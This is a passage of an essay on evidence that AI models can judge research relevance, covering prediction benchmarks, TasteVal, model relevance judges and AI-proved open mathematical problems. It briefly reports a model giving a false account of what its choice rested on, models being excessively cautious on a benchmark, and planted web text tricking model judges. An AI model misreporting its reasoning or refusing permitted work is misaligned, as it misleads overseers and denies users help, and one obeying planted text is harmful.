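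BrainBench shows that a model can beat the average expert. It is weaker evidence that a model can beat every expert, because the human scores are group averages and self-rated expertise is a poor way to find the best people. The best judge of a given abstract might be a rival working on the same problem, and probably few such people took part. The results came out after the training text, but the experiments were of familiar kinds. The question setters had also decided which finding mattered and offered a single alternative to it, whereas a scientist planning a study isn't given a list of possible results.

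### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench easy and set a task in which both options are real. The test-taker reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety rules, and predicts which will work better. The correct answer is the method that did better on more benchmarks in published experiments.

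Their system combined a program that looks up related papers with a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. For the human comparison, they recruited 25 AI researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair.

The system was right on 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%). A majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), slightly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also counted just the best-scoring expert on each topic, and these five people together were right on 27 (60.0%).

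The system's lead over the best experts is thus only two pairs, and the 60% overstates the experts' ability because the researchers chose them after seeing their scores. The 45 pairs covered five topics, so each expert judged about nine. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would score about 69% on average. These experts therefore showed no sign of being able to predict the outcomes.

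The experts didn't agree much with each other either. An individual expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if five people voted by tossing coins. The experts did share at least one bias, often preferring the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one. The system mostly avoided this mistake.

Perhaps nobody can predict such results well in nine minutes, or these researchers may not have been the best at it. About a third of them had never published on their assigned topic. The system clearly has some ability, since it scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but no people took that longer test.

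Reading research papers wasn't enough to give GPT-4.1 this ability. Before it was trained on experimental outcomes, it was right on only about half of the full set, even with the same program looking up papers. Guessing independently each time would score 25%, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. Most of the system's advantage came from learning the results of thousands of experiments. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering gave only 48%, so spelling out an argument, as an expert would, didn't help here.

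One of their smaller experiments supports the argument about what writers leave out. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored 42.0%. Giving it the abstracts of related papers lowered its score to 38.8%, while summaries of the full papers raised it to 53.0%. The abstracts made the model favour older ideas. The full papers contained details that would have corrected this, but the writers had left them out of the abstracts.

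Researchers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a system could often pick the winner of a published comparison by choosing whichever idea seems newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also did not much reduce its accuracy.

They also tried the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Experts had spent over 100 hours on average carrying out each idea to see whether it beat an existing method. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). This is the study's best test of cases that no writer has faced, but the sample is so small that random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. No experts made predictions on these pairs for comparison.

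Later work confirms that models can learn this task, but not that they do it better than people. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on over 10,000 comparisons from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on new pairs about language processing, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it scored 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5. Another version of the model scored 67.5% on test pairs from Wen and colleagues.

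Mule and colleagues also trained some models to explain their choices. One sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, though the descriptions contained no dates. So a model can choose well and still give a false account of what its choice was based on.

In both studies, someone had already narrowed the problem to two ideas and written a clear description of each. Most judging of relevance in research happens earlier, when a scientist has to decide which of hundreds of possible ideas deserve attention.

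### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) replaces the fixed options with eight open-ended problems in AI research. These are kept private so that models can't learn the answers, but the paper includes a sample problem that isn't in the test. In the sample, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is to make a small model trained on the chosen text as good as possible at predicting good-quality text. The raw pages include news and encyclopedia articles, but also menus, cookie notices and spam, so the task is largely to decide what to leave out.

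Normally, a researcher who programs well can get further than one who has better ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this advantage by having one coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, do the programming for every person and model taking the test. Each participant describes an experiment in words, and the agent writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the numbers. The agent isn't allowed to fill in missing research decisions, interpret the results or suggest what to try next, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

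Each attempt could use 40 hours of processor time. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard for it.

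The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = processor time the best expert attempt needed to reach a score / processor time the model needed to reach it

If the best expert attempt took all 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The table also compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

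| | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
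| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval for the multiplier lies entirely above 1. Its multiplier is 2.3, but its final scores were only 14% better than the experts'. This can happen when the last hours of an attempt add little, because a slightly better method then saves a lot of time. The 2.3 is also partly an estimate. Once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison can't show how far ahead it is, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 and converted the result.

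The human standard is demanding in one respect, because it combines the best attempts of different people, while the model's figure averages six attempts per problem. But with 24 experts and eight problems, "best" means the best of about three people, and the leading specialist on a problem might have done much better.

The experts may also have found it awkward to work through a coding agent. A monitor rejected an average of about 5.6 proposals in each of the best expert attempts, but only 0.5 in each attempt by Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals were rejected for leaving out details. These rejections used no processor time, though, and the best experts still proposed about twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5.

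The strongest experts were better than the models at judging which results mattered. They began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less evidence to tell a real improvement from luck. It also tended to test several changes in one experiment, while people usually tested one at a time.

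Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort the submitted solutions by originality. None of the 540 solutions from models contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods or adapted one. But the experts didn't invent anything either, and 72% of their solutions combined known methods. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for invention, or these problems may not need it. In either case, the models seem to have succeeded by combining different writers' knowledge and running experiments to find which combinations work.

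In TasteVal, as in the other studies, each problem comes with a score to improve. In real research, people often have to decide what to measure, which is an important part of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems that didn't reveal how solutions would be scored. On these, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't try these versions and might have done worse on them too.

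When the score was missing, the newer model, Opus 5, was better at working out what it needed to know. It often guessed what the hidden test data would be like and looked for public data to match. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which was often a poor guide to the final score.

Opus 5.5 beat the best sampled experts on average. It is less clear whether it beat them on each problem, because multipliers often differed enormously between problems. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and checked that nobody had posted solutions, but they chose problems typical of AI research. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

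### Judging search results

Search engine researchers have compared people and models on the most literal kind of relevance judgment, whether a document answers a search. To measure an engine's quality, they need a judgment on each document it returns. Trained assessors have traditionally made these judgments, but a model can make them far more cheaply. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes an early trial in which judgments from a model and from highly trained assessors produced similar rankings of competing systems.

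*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites later research in which models' verdicts correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than those of crowdworkers. Rankings of search systems changed little when models replaced the assessors, with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or higher. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At a tau of 0.8, 90% of pairs are in the same order, so two rankings of 20 search systems would differ on 19 of the 190 pairs.

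Rankings can agree even when the judgments used to produce them differ, because errors about individual documents may cancel out over many searches. *LLMs as Assessors* also cites an argument that models often miss the finer distinctions people make between more and less relevant documents.

These studies can't show that a model meets any of the three standards against trained assessors, because they treat the assessors' verdicts as correct by definition, just as CORE-100 treated the raters' majority. Soboroff makes this argument in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Suppose an assessor judges 100 documents and gets 10 wrong. A system that judged all 100 correctly would score 90%, while one that made only the assessor's 10 mistakes would score 100%. Using a model as the judge has the same limit, because no system could then appear better than that model.

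The same limit applies to tests of research judgment that use experts' opinions as the answers. Anthropic built one from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. A model that scored 90% would be better than a typical researcher at predicting which proposals this group prefers, but the proposals it chose might still turn out to be worse research.

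Soboroff points out that an exam can show a model outscoring people because the people taking it don't supply the correct answers. The same is true of BrainBench, TasteVal and the test by Wen and colleagues, which take their correct answers from experiments.

A model is a particularly risky judge of other models. Clarke and Dietz, in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), report that model judges tend to favour search systems based on language models. If the judge and the search system make the same mistakes, the test will count those mistakes as correct. People can also plant text in a web page that tricks a model into judging the page relevant. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) therefore recommends using models to find promising systems, which people can then evaluate more carefully.

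Clarke and Dietz go further and argue that only people can determine relevance, because a model isn't carrying out a task for which it needs the information. This is a version of the argument from concern, but it also counts against trained assessors, who usually judge searches they didn't need to make themselves. Assessors can also lack the necessary knowledge. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* gives the example of deciding whether a document about diabetes is relevant to child trafficking. A model might suggest a connection that an assessor would miss, although somebody would have to check that it was real. A fairer comparison would give people investigating child trafficking the documents chosen by the model and those chosen by the assessors, and measure which set helped them more.

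## AI discoveries, and how much of them prediction explains

Solving an open mathematical problem is a harder test than these comparisons with experts, because mathematicians have often had decades to work on it. If nobody has found a proof, nobody has picked out the facts and methods that would give one. A model that finds a proof has therefore done better than the best writer on that problem.

AI models solved many open problems in the autumn of 2026. The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard problems are for computers, describes the release in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). He adds that AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so there were more than 3,700.

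In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which a long search could find without good judgment, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

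These counts don't show how the models chose their ideas, so two of the results are worth following in more detail.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but they still differ only in that every sign in the permanent is a plus. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that they can't do the same for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

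On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs written by their models. Anthropic's proof shows that, for an *n* × *n* table, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. If *c* is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this is *n*³ when log *n* is 27 and *n*¹⁰ when log *n* is 1,000. The power of *n* keeps rising, so no fixed power is ever enough. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

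Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had already proposed a plan for this problem, Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry to separate the permanent from the determinant. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The proof adapts a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with an argument about the rank of a matrix and the other by diagonalization.

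Diagonalization goes back to the nineteenth century. Given a list of endless strings of digits, you can write a string that isn't on the list by making its first digit differ from the first string's first digit, its second digit from the second string's second digit, and so on. Complexity theorists use the same trick to construct something that differs from everything a small computation can produce. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it "the oldest trick in the book". As he understands the two papers, both do a difficult kind of "compression" before they diagonalize.

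Choosing this route was a judgment of relevance. Anyone who followed the best-known plan would have looked for the answer in geometry, but the models found it by adapting an old technique. The proof is still more than a routine combination of old ingredients. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Most of the novelty is probably in the compression, although Aaronson was writing only a day after the release and said he understood little of the proofs so far.

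The two companies published about four hours apart, and their proofs look similar. Unless OpenAI's model reworked Anthropic's proof in that time, two separately trained models came to much the same idea. This suggests that existing mathematics pointed to the idea more clearly than people had realised.

### The operator with no invariant subspace

If you spin a globe, the line through its poles stays where it is. That line is an invariant subspace, a flat part of a space that a transformation maps into itself. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers has one. The invariant subspace problem is whether this is still true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles are still defined. The transformation, or "operator", can stretch vectors only up to some fixed factor, and the subspace can't be just the zero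 point or the whole space.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts the history of the problem. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no invariant subspace in more general spaces. But for Hilbert spaces, mathematicians later made several attempts to prove that an invariant subspace always exists. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013, then withdrew their paper because of a gap in the argument. Enflo claimed a proof in 2023.

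Anthropic's model Claude proved that not every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. The paper, which Anthropic released on 2 December, constructs a counterexample in only five pages. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, Claude had read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results.

OpenAI's result was about *hyperinvariant* subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if the operator *T* and every operator that commutes with *T* map it into itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. Ruling out hyperinvariant subspaces is easier than ruling out invariant ones, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces may still have invariant subspaces. OpenAI's construction uses projections that commute with *T* to separate its blocks.

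Those projections make the construction unusable for the harder problem. A projection *P* leaves every point in its own range where it is, so *Px* = *x* for any such point. If *P* commutes with *T*, then

*Tx* = *TPx* = *PTx*

and *Tx* is also in the range of *P*. The range is therefore an invariant subspace, which is exactly what the new operator must not have. Claude's construction also uses blocks, but instead of separating them with commuting projections, it links copies of the same block through small perturbations.

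Claude had to see that a solution to an easier problem was useful even though one of its central features had to be dropped. That was a good judgment of relevance, but it is less clear that specialists would have missed it. They had had little time to try the same thing, because OpenAI's construction was only about a month old when Claude read it. The construction also came from an OpenAI model, so Claude was building on work that wasn't written by a human.

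### New ideas and overlooked combinations

Some other results leave less doubt that people had overlooked something. In August 2026, Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic explains that Claude combined results by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues with a paper that Bombieri had published in 2000. Other mathematicians already had access to all of these papers. Anthropic says the crucial step was to treat the zeros on the line and any zeros off it in one calculation.

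OpenAI's October release included an even better example, a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist. These hypothetical zeros of related functions would have meant that prime numbers behave very strangely. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians, mostly working with AI, then found simpler and simpler proofs. One by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, is three pages long and relies on "more elementary classical machinery".

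Andrew Granville, a number theorist, told Quanta that he and others had tried for decades to prove this. If three pages of classical methods are enough, the mathematicians already had the facts they needed, though a short proof can rely on long ones that it only cites. They knew the methods but didn't find the right way to combine them, and Dennett's first robot failed for the same reason.

In at least one case, the central idea seems to have been new. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it for much of her career when OpenAI's model proved it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, reproduces messages in which she says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also calls it "some alien craziness", though she still thinks a proof using a more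 natural code might exist. This was her reaction on the first night, and she found the paper almost unreadable, but few people were better placed to recognise the idea if it was already known.

Models also disproved some of the field's assumptions. The usual way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers have long tried to find the smallest possible exponent, called ω. OpenAI showed in October that ω is at most 2.25, then proved in November that it can't be lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω was 2. He didn't share their confidence, but he expected that proving ω was greater than 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP.

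Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, admits a different oversight in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). He had considered that someone might improve on 2.25, and that a long time without an improvement might suggest 2.25 was the best possible. But he writes, "I never even thought about the option of a proof of a lower bound."

A model that only gave the most common expert opinion would have said that ω is 2. But mathematical text, like the accident report, contains more than its writers' opinions, and a reader can work out from the definitions and theorems that the majority is wrong.

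### What people supplied

People had chosen these problems and explained why they mattered. For example, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in 2009 about polynomials, which are functions built by adding and multiplying variables. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a function is simple enough and its value varies, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. They proved that if this were true, quantum computers would have no very large advantage on a broad class of problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI has now proved the conjecture.

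People also supplied a way to recognise success. Many of the proofs have a version written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) made this comparison for Claude's operator and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not just the more general spaces that Enflo and Read had dealt with. The audit also removed the requirement that a subspace be "closed", meaning that it contains its limit points. The statement is false without that condition, and Lean rejected the proof.

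The people involved sometimes contributed few of the ideas. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster way to find the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They write, in a passage Aaronson quotes, that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked and simplified the result.

Early in November 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. By then he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. After the VP ≠ VNP result, he still thought P versus NP was far out of reach "for man or machine".

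Mathematics also avoids one of the main difficulties with learning from text, because a well-stated problem includes everything that determines its answer, while a vet's notes may leave out the rubber floor. The discoveries show that models can find the decisive facts when the text states or implies them, but not whether models can do so when those facts are missing from the text.

### Giving a base model many tries

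All the models behind these discoveries were trained further after learning to predict text, so the discoveries don't show that prediction gave the models their judgment. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics especially well, because a program can check a final answer or a formal proof and reward the model.

One way to separate the two contributions is to let a base model try each problem many times. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

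1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. It typically produces two or three right answers and more than 250 wrong ones, so this is only useful if something can pick out the right ones. Lean can do that for formal proofs. Choosing the most common answer fails if any one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

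Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, mostly using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one try per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from. With enough tries, often 128 or 256, the base models caught up and usually solved more problems. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

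An invented example shows how a base model can overtake a trained one when both get more tries. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 80 of them but no chance on the other 20. With one try per problem, the base model solves one problem on average and the trained model solves 72. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solves about 92 and the trained model 80. Training has made the model far more reliable, but the model no longer produces some ideas that would occasionally have worked.

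Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied mainly helped models find solutions that the base model could already produce. But a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved problems it couldn't solve before. So learning to predict better writers could extend a model's abilities when reinforcement learning did not.

### Studies that dispute this

A model can get the right answer without reasoning well. Researchers often test models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 256 times on each problem would get about 23% of the problems right at least once. But Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning among them. Lucky guesses are also much less likely in programming, where the code has to pass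 tests.

Xumeng Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took up this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a try as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the reinforcement-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on that contest even with many tries. However, another language model graded the reasoning, and its grades may have been biased towards the tidy solutions that trained models write.

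In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed on every try. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it wasn't a base model in the strict sense.

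The disagreement is partly about what counts as being "able" to solve a problem. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write every proof. Suppose a proof needs ten good choices in a row, and the base model makes each one 10% of the time. It will get all ten right once in 10 billion tries, on average. If reinforcement learning raises each choice to 70%, the model will get all ten right about 2.8% of the time and almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 tries.

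In this example, training with reward added no new steps, because the base model could already produce each of the right ones. Yet the full proof came within reach only after the training. So Yue and colleagues could be right about individual steps while their critics are right about long solutions. Solving an open problem such as VP ≠ VNP probably requires many such choices, so repeated sampling on contest problems is a poor guide to whether a base model could have solved one.

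Some of the preference for good answers may also be in the base model already. Karan and Du (2025) used no reward in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely next word, but they favoured answers that were likely *as a whole* under the base model. Suppose a model starts with step A 60% of the time, then splits evenly between six continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. It starts with step B 40% of the time and always continues the same way, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. A low temperature favours A, while their method favours B. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, their method brought base models close to the single-try scores of reinforcement-trained ones, but it used much more computation per answer.

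These experiments used models that are now old and were small even in 2025. Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on the base models behind the 2026 discoveries.

### Base models on new puzzles

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, show what base models fail to do on their own. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. If the rule is to fill in every closed shape, the solver has to notice that the shapes matter and that, say, their colours don't. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that base models still did poorly on these puzzles, long after models with later training had largely mastered them.

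A base model's low score could mean that it never produces the right rule, or that it produces the rule too rarely for it to show up in a single answer. A 2024 experiment by Greenblatt suggests the second, although it used GPT-4o, which had been trained further as an assistant. Greenblatt had the model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than GPT-4o solved when asked directly. The model could write correct programs for these puzzles, but it couldn't yet pick them out without checking them against the examples.

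### What a prediction score captures

How much prediction contributes is now also a practical dispute between companies. OpenAI's leaders have suggested using log-perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, to define agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December 2026, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because this can make a model more capable without making it a better predictor.

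OpenAI's record fits parts of both views. The major mathematical results arrived with a much better predictor than GPT-4, but models had already become much more capable while prediction hardly improved. Reinforcement learning also advanced over the same years, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. Even if a model got better at choosing the one idea on which a proof depends, its average prediction score across all tokens would barely change.

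### Candidates and preferences

The evidence is consistent with prediction supplying most of the candidate ideas and training with reward teaching the model which to prefer. If so, a base model might produce the decisive fact only occasionally, and later training might make the model put it first. These roles overlap, since base models already favour some ideas over others, and long training with reward can lead to solutions that a base model would almost never produce.

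Answers can be much harder to check outside mathematics, as with the lame horse. A base model that has read about footballers on artificial turf might blame the rubber floor in one out of every 100 diagnoses. If a company could reward the model for correct diagnoses, the model might learn to ask about floors whenever a horse's surroundings have changed. But to check the diagnoses, someone would have to replace the floor, wait several weeks and rule out other reasons for the horse's recovery, then repeat this for many horses. A proof checker needs no such trials, and TasteVal and the ARC-AGI-3 games also give models quick feedback on whether an idea worked.

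A model could carry over habits from mathematics, such as testing a tempting idea before relying on it, but the mathematical discoveries don't show how well it would do so. Reward can also teach the wrong preference, which may be why models were excessively cautious on CORE-100.
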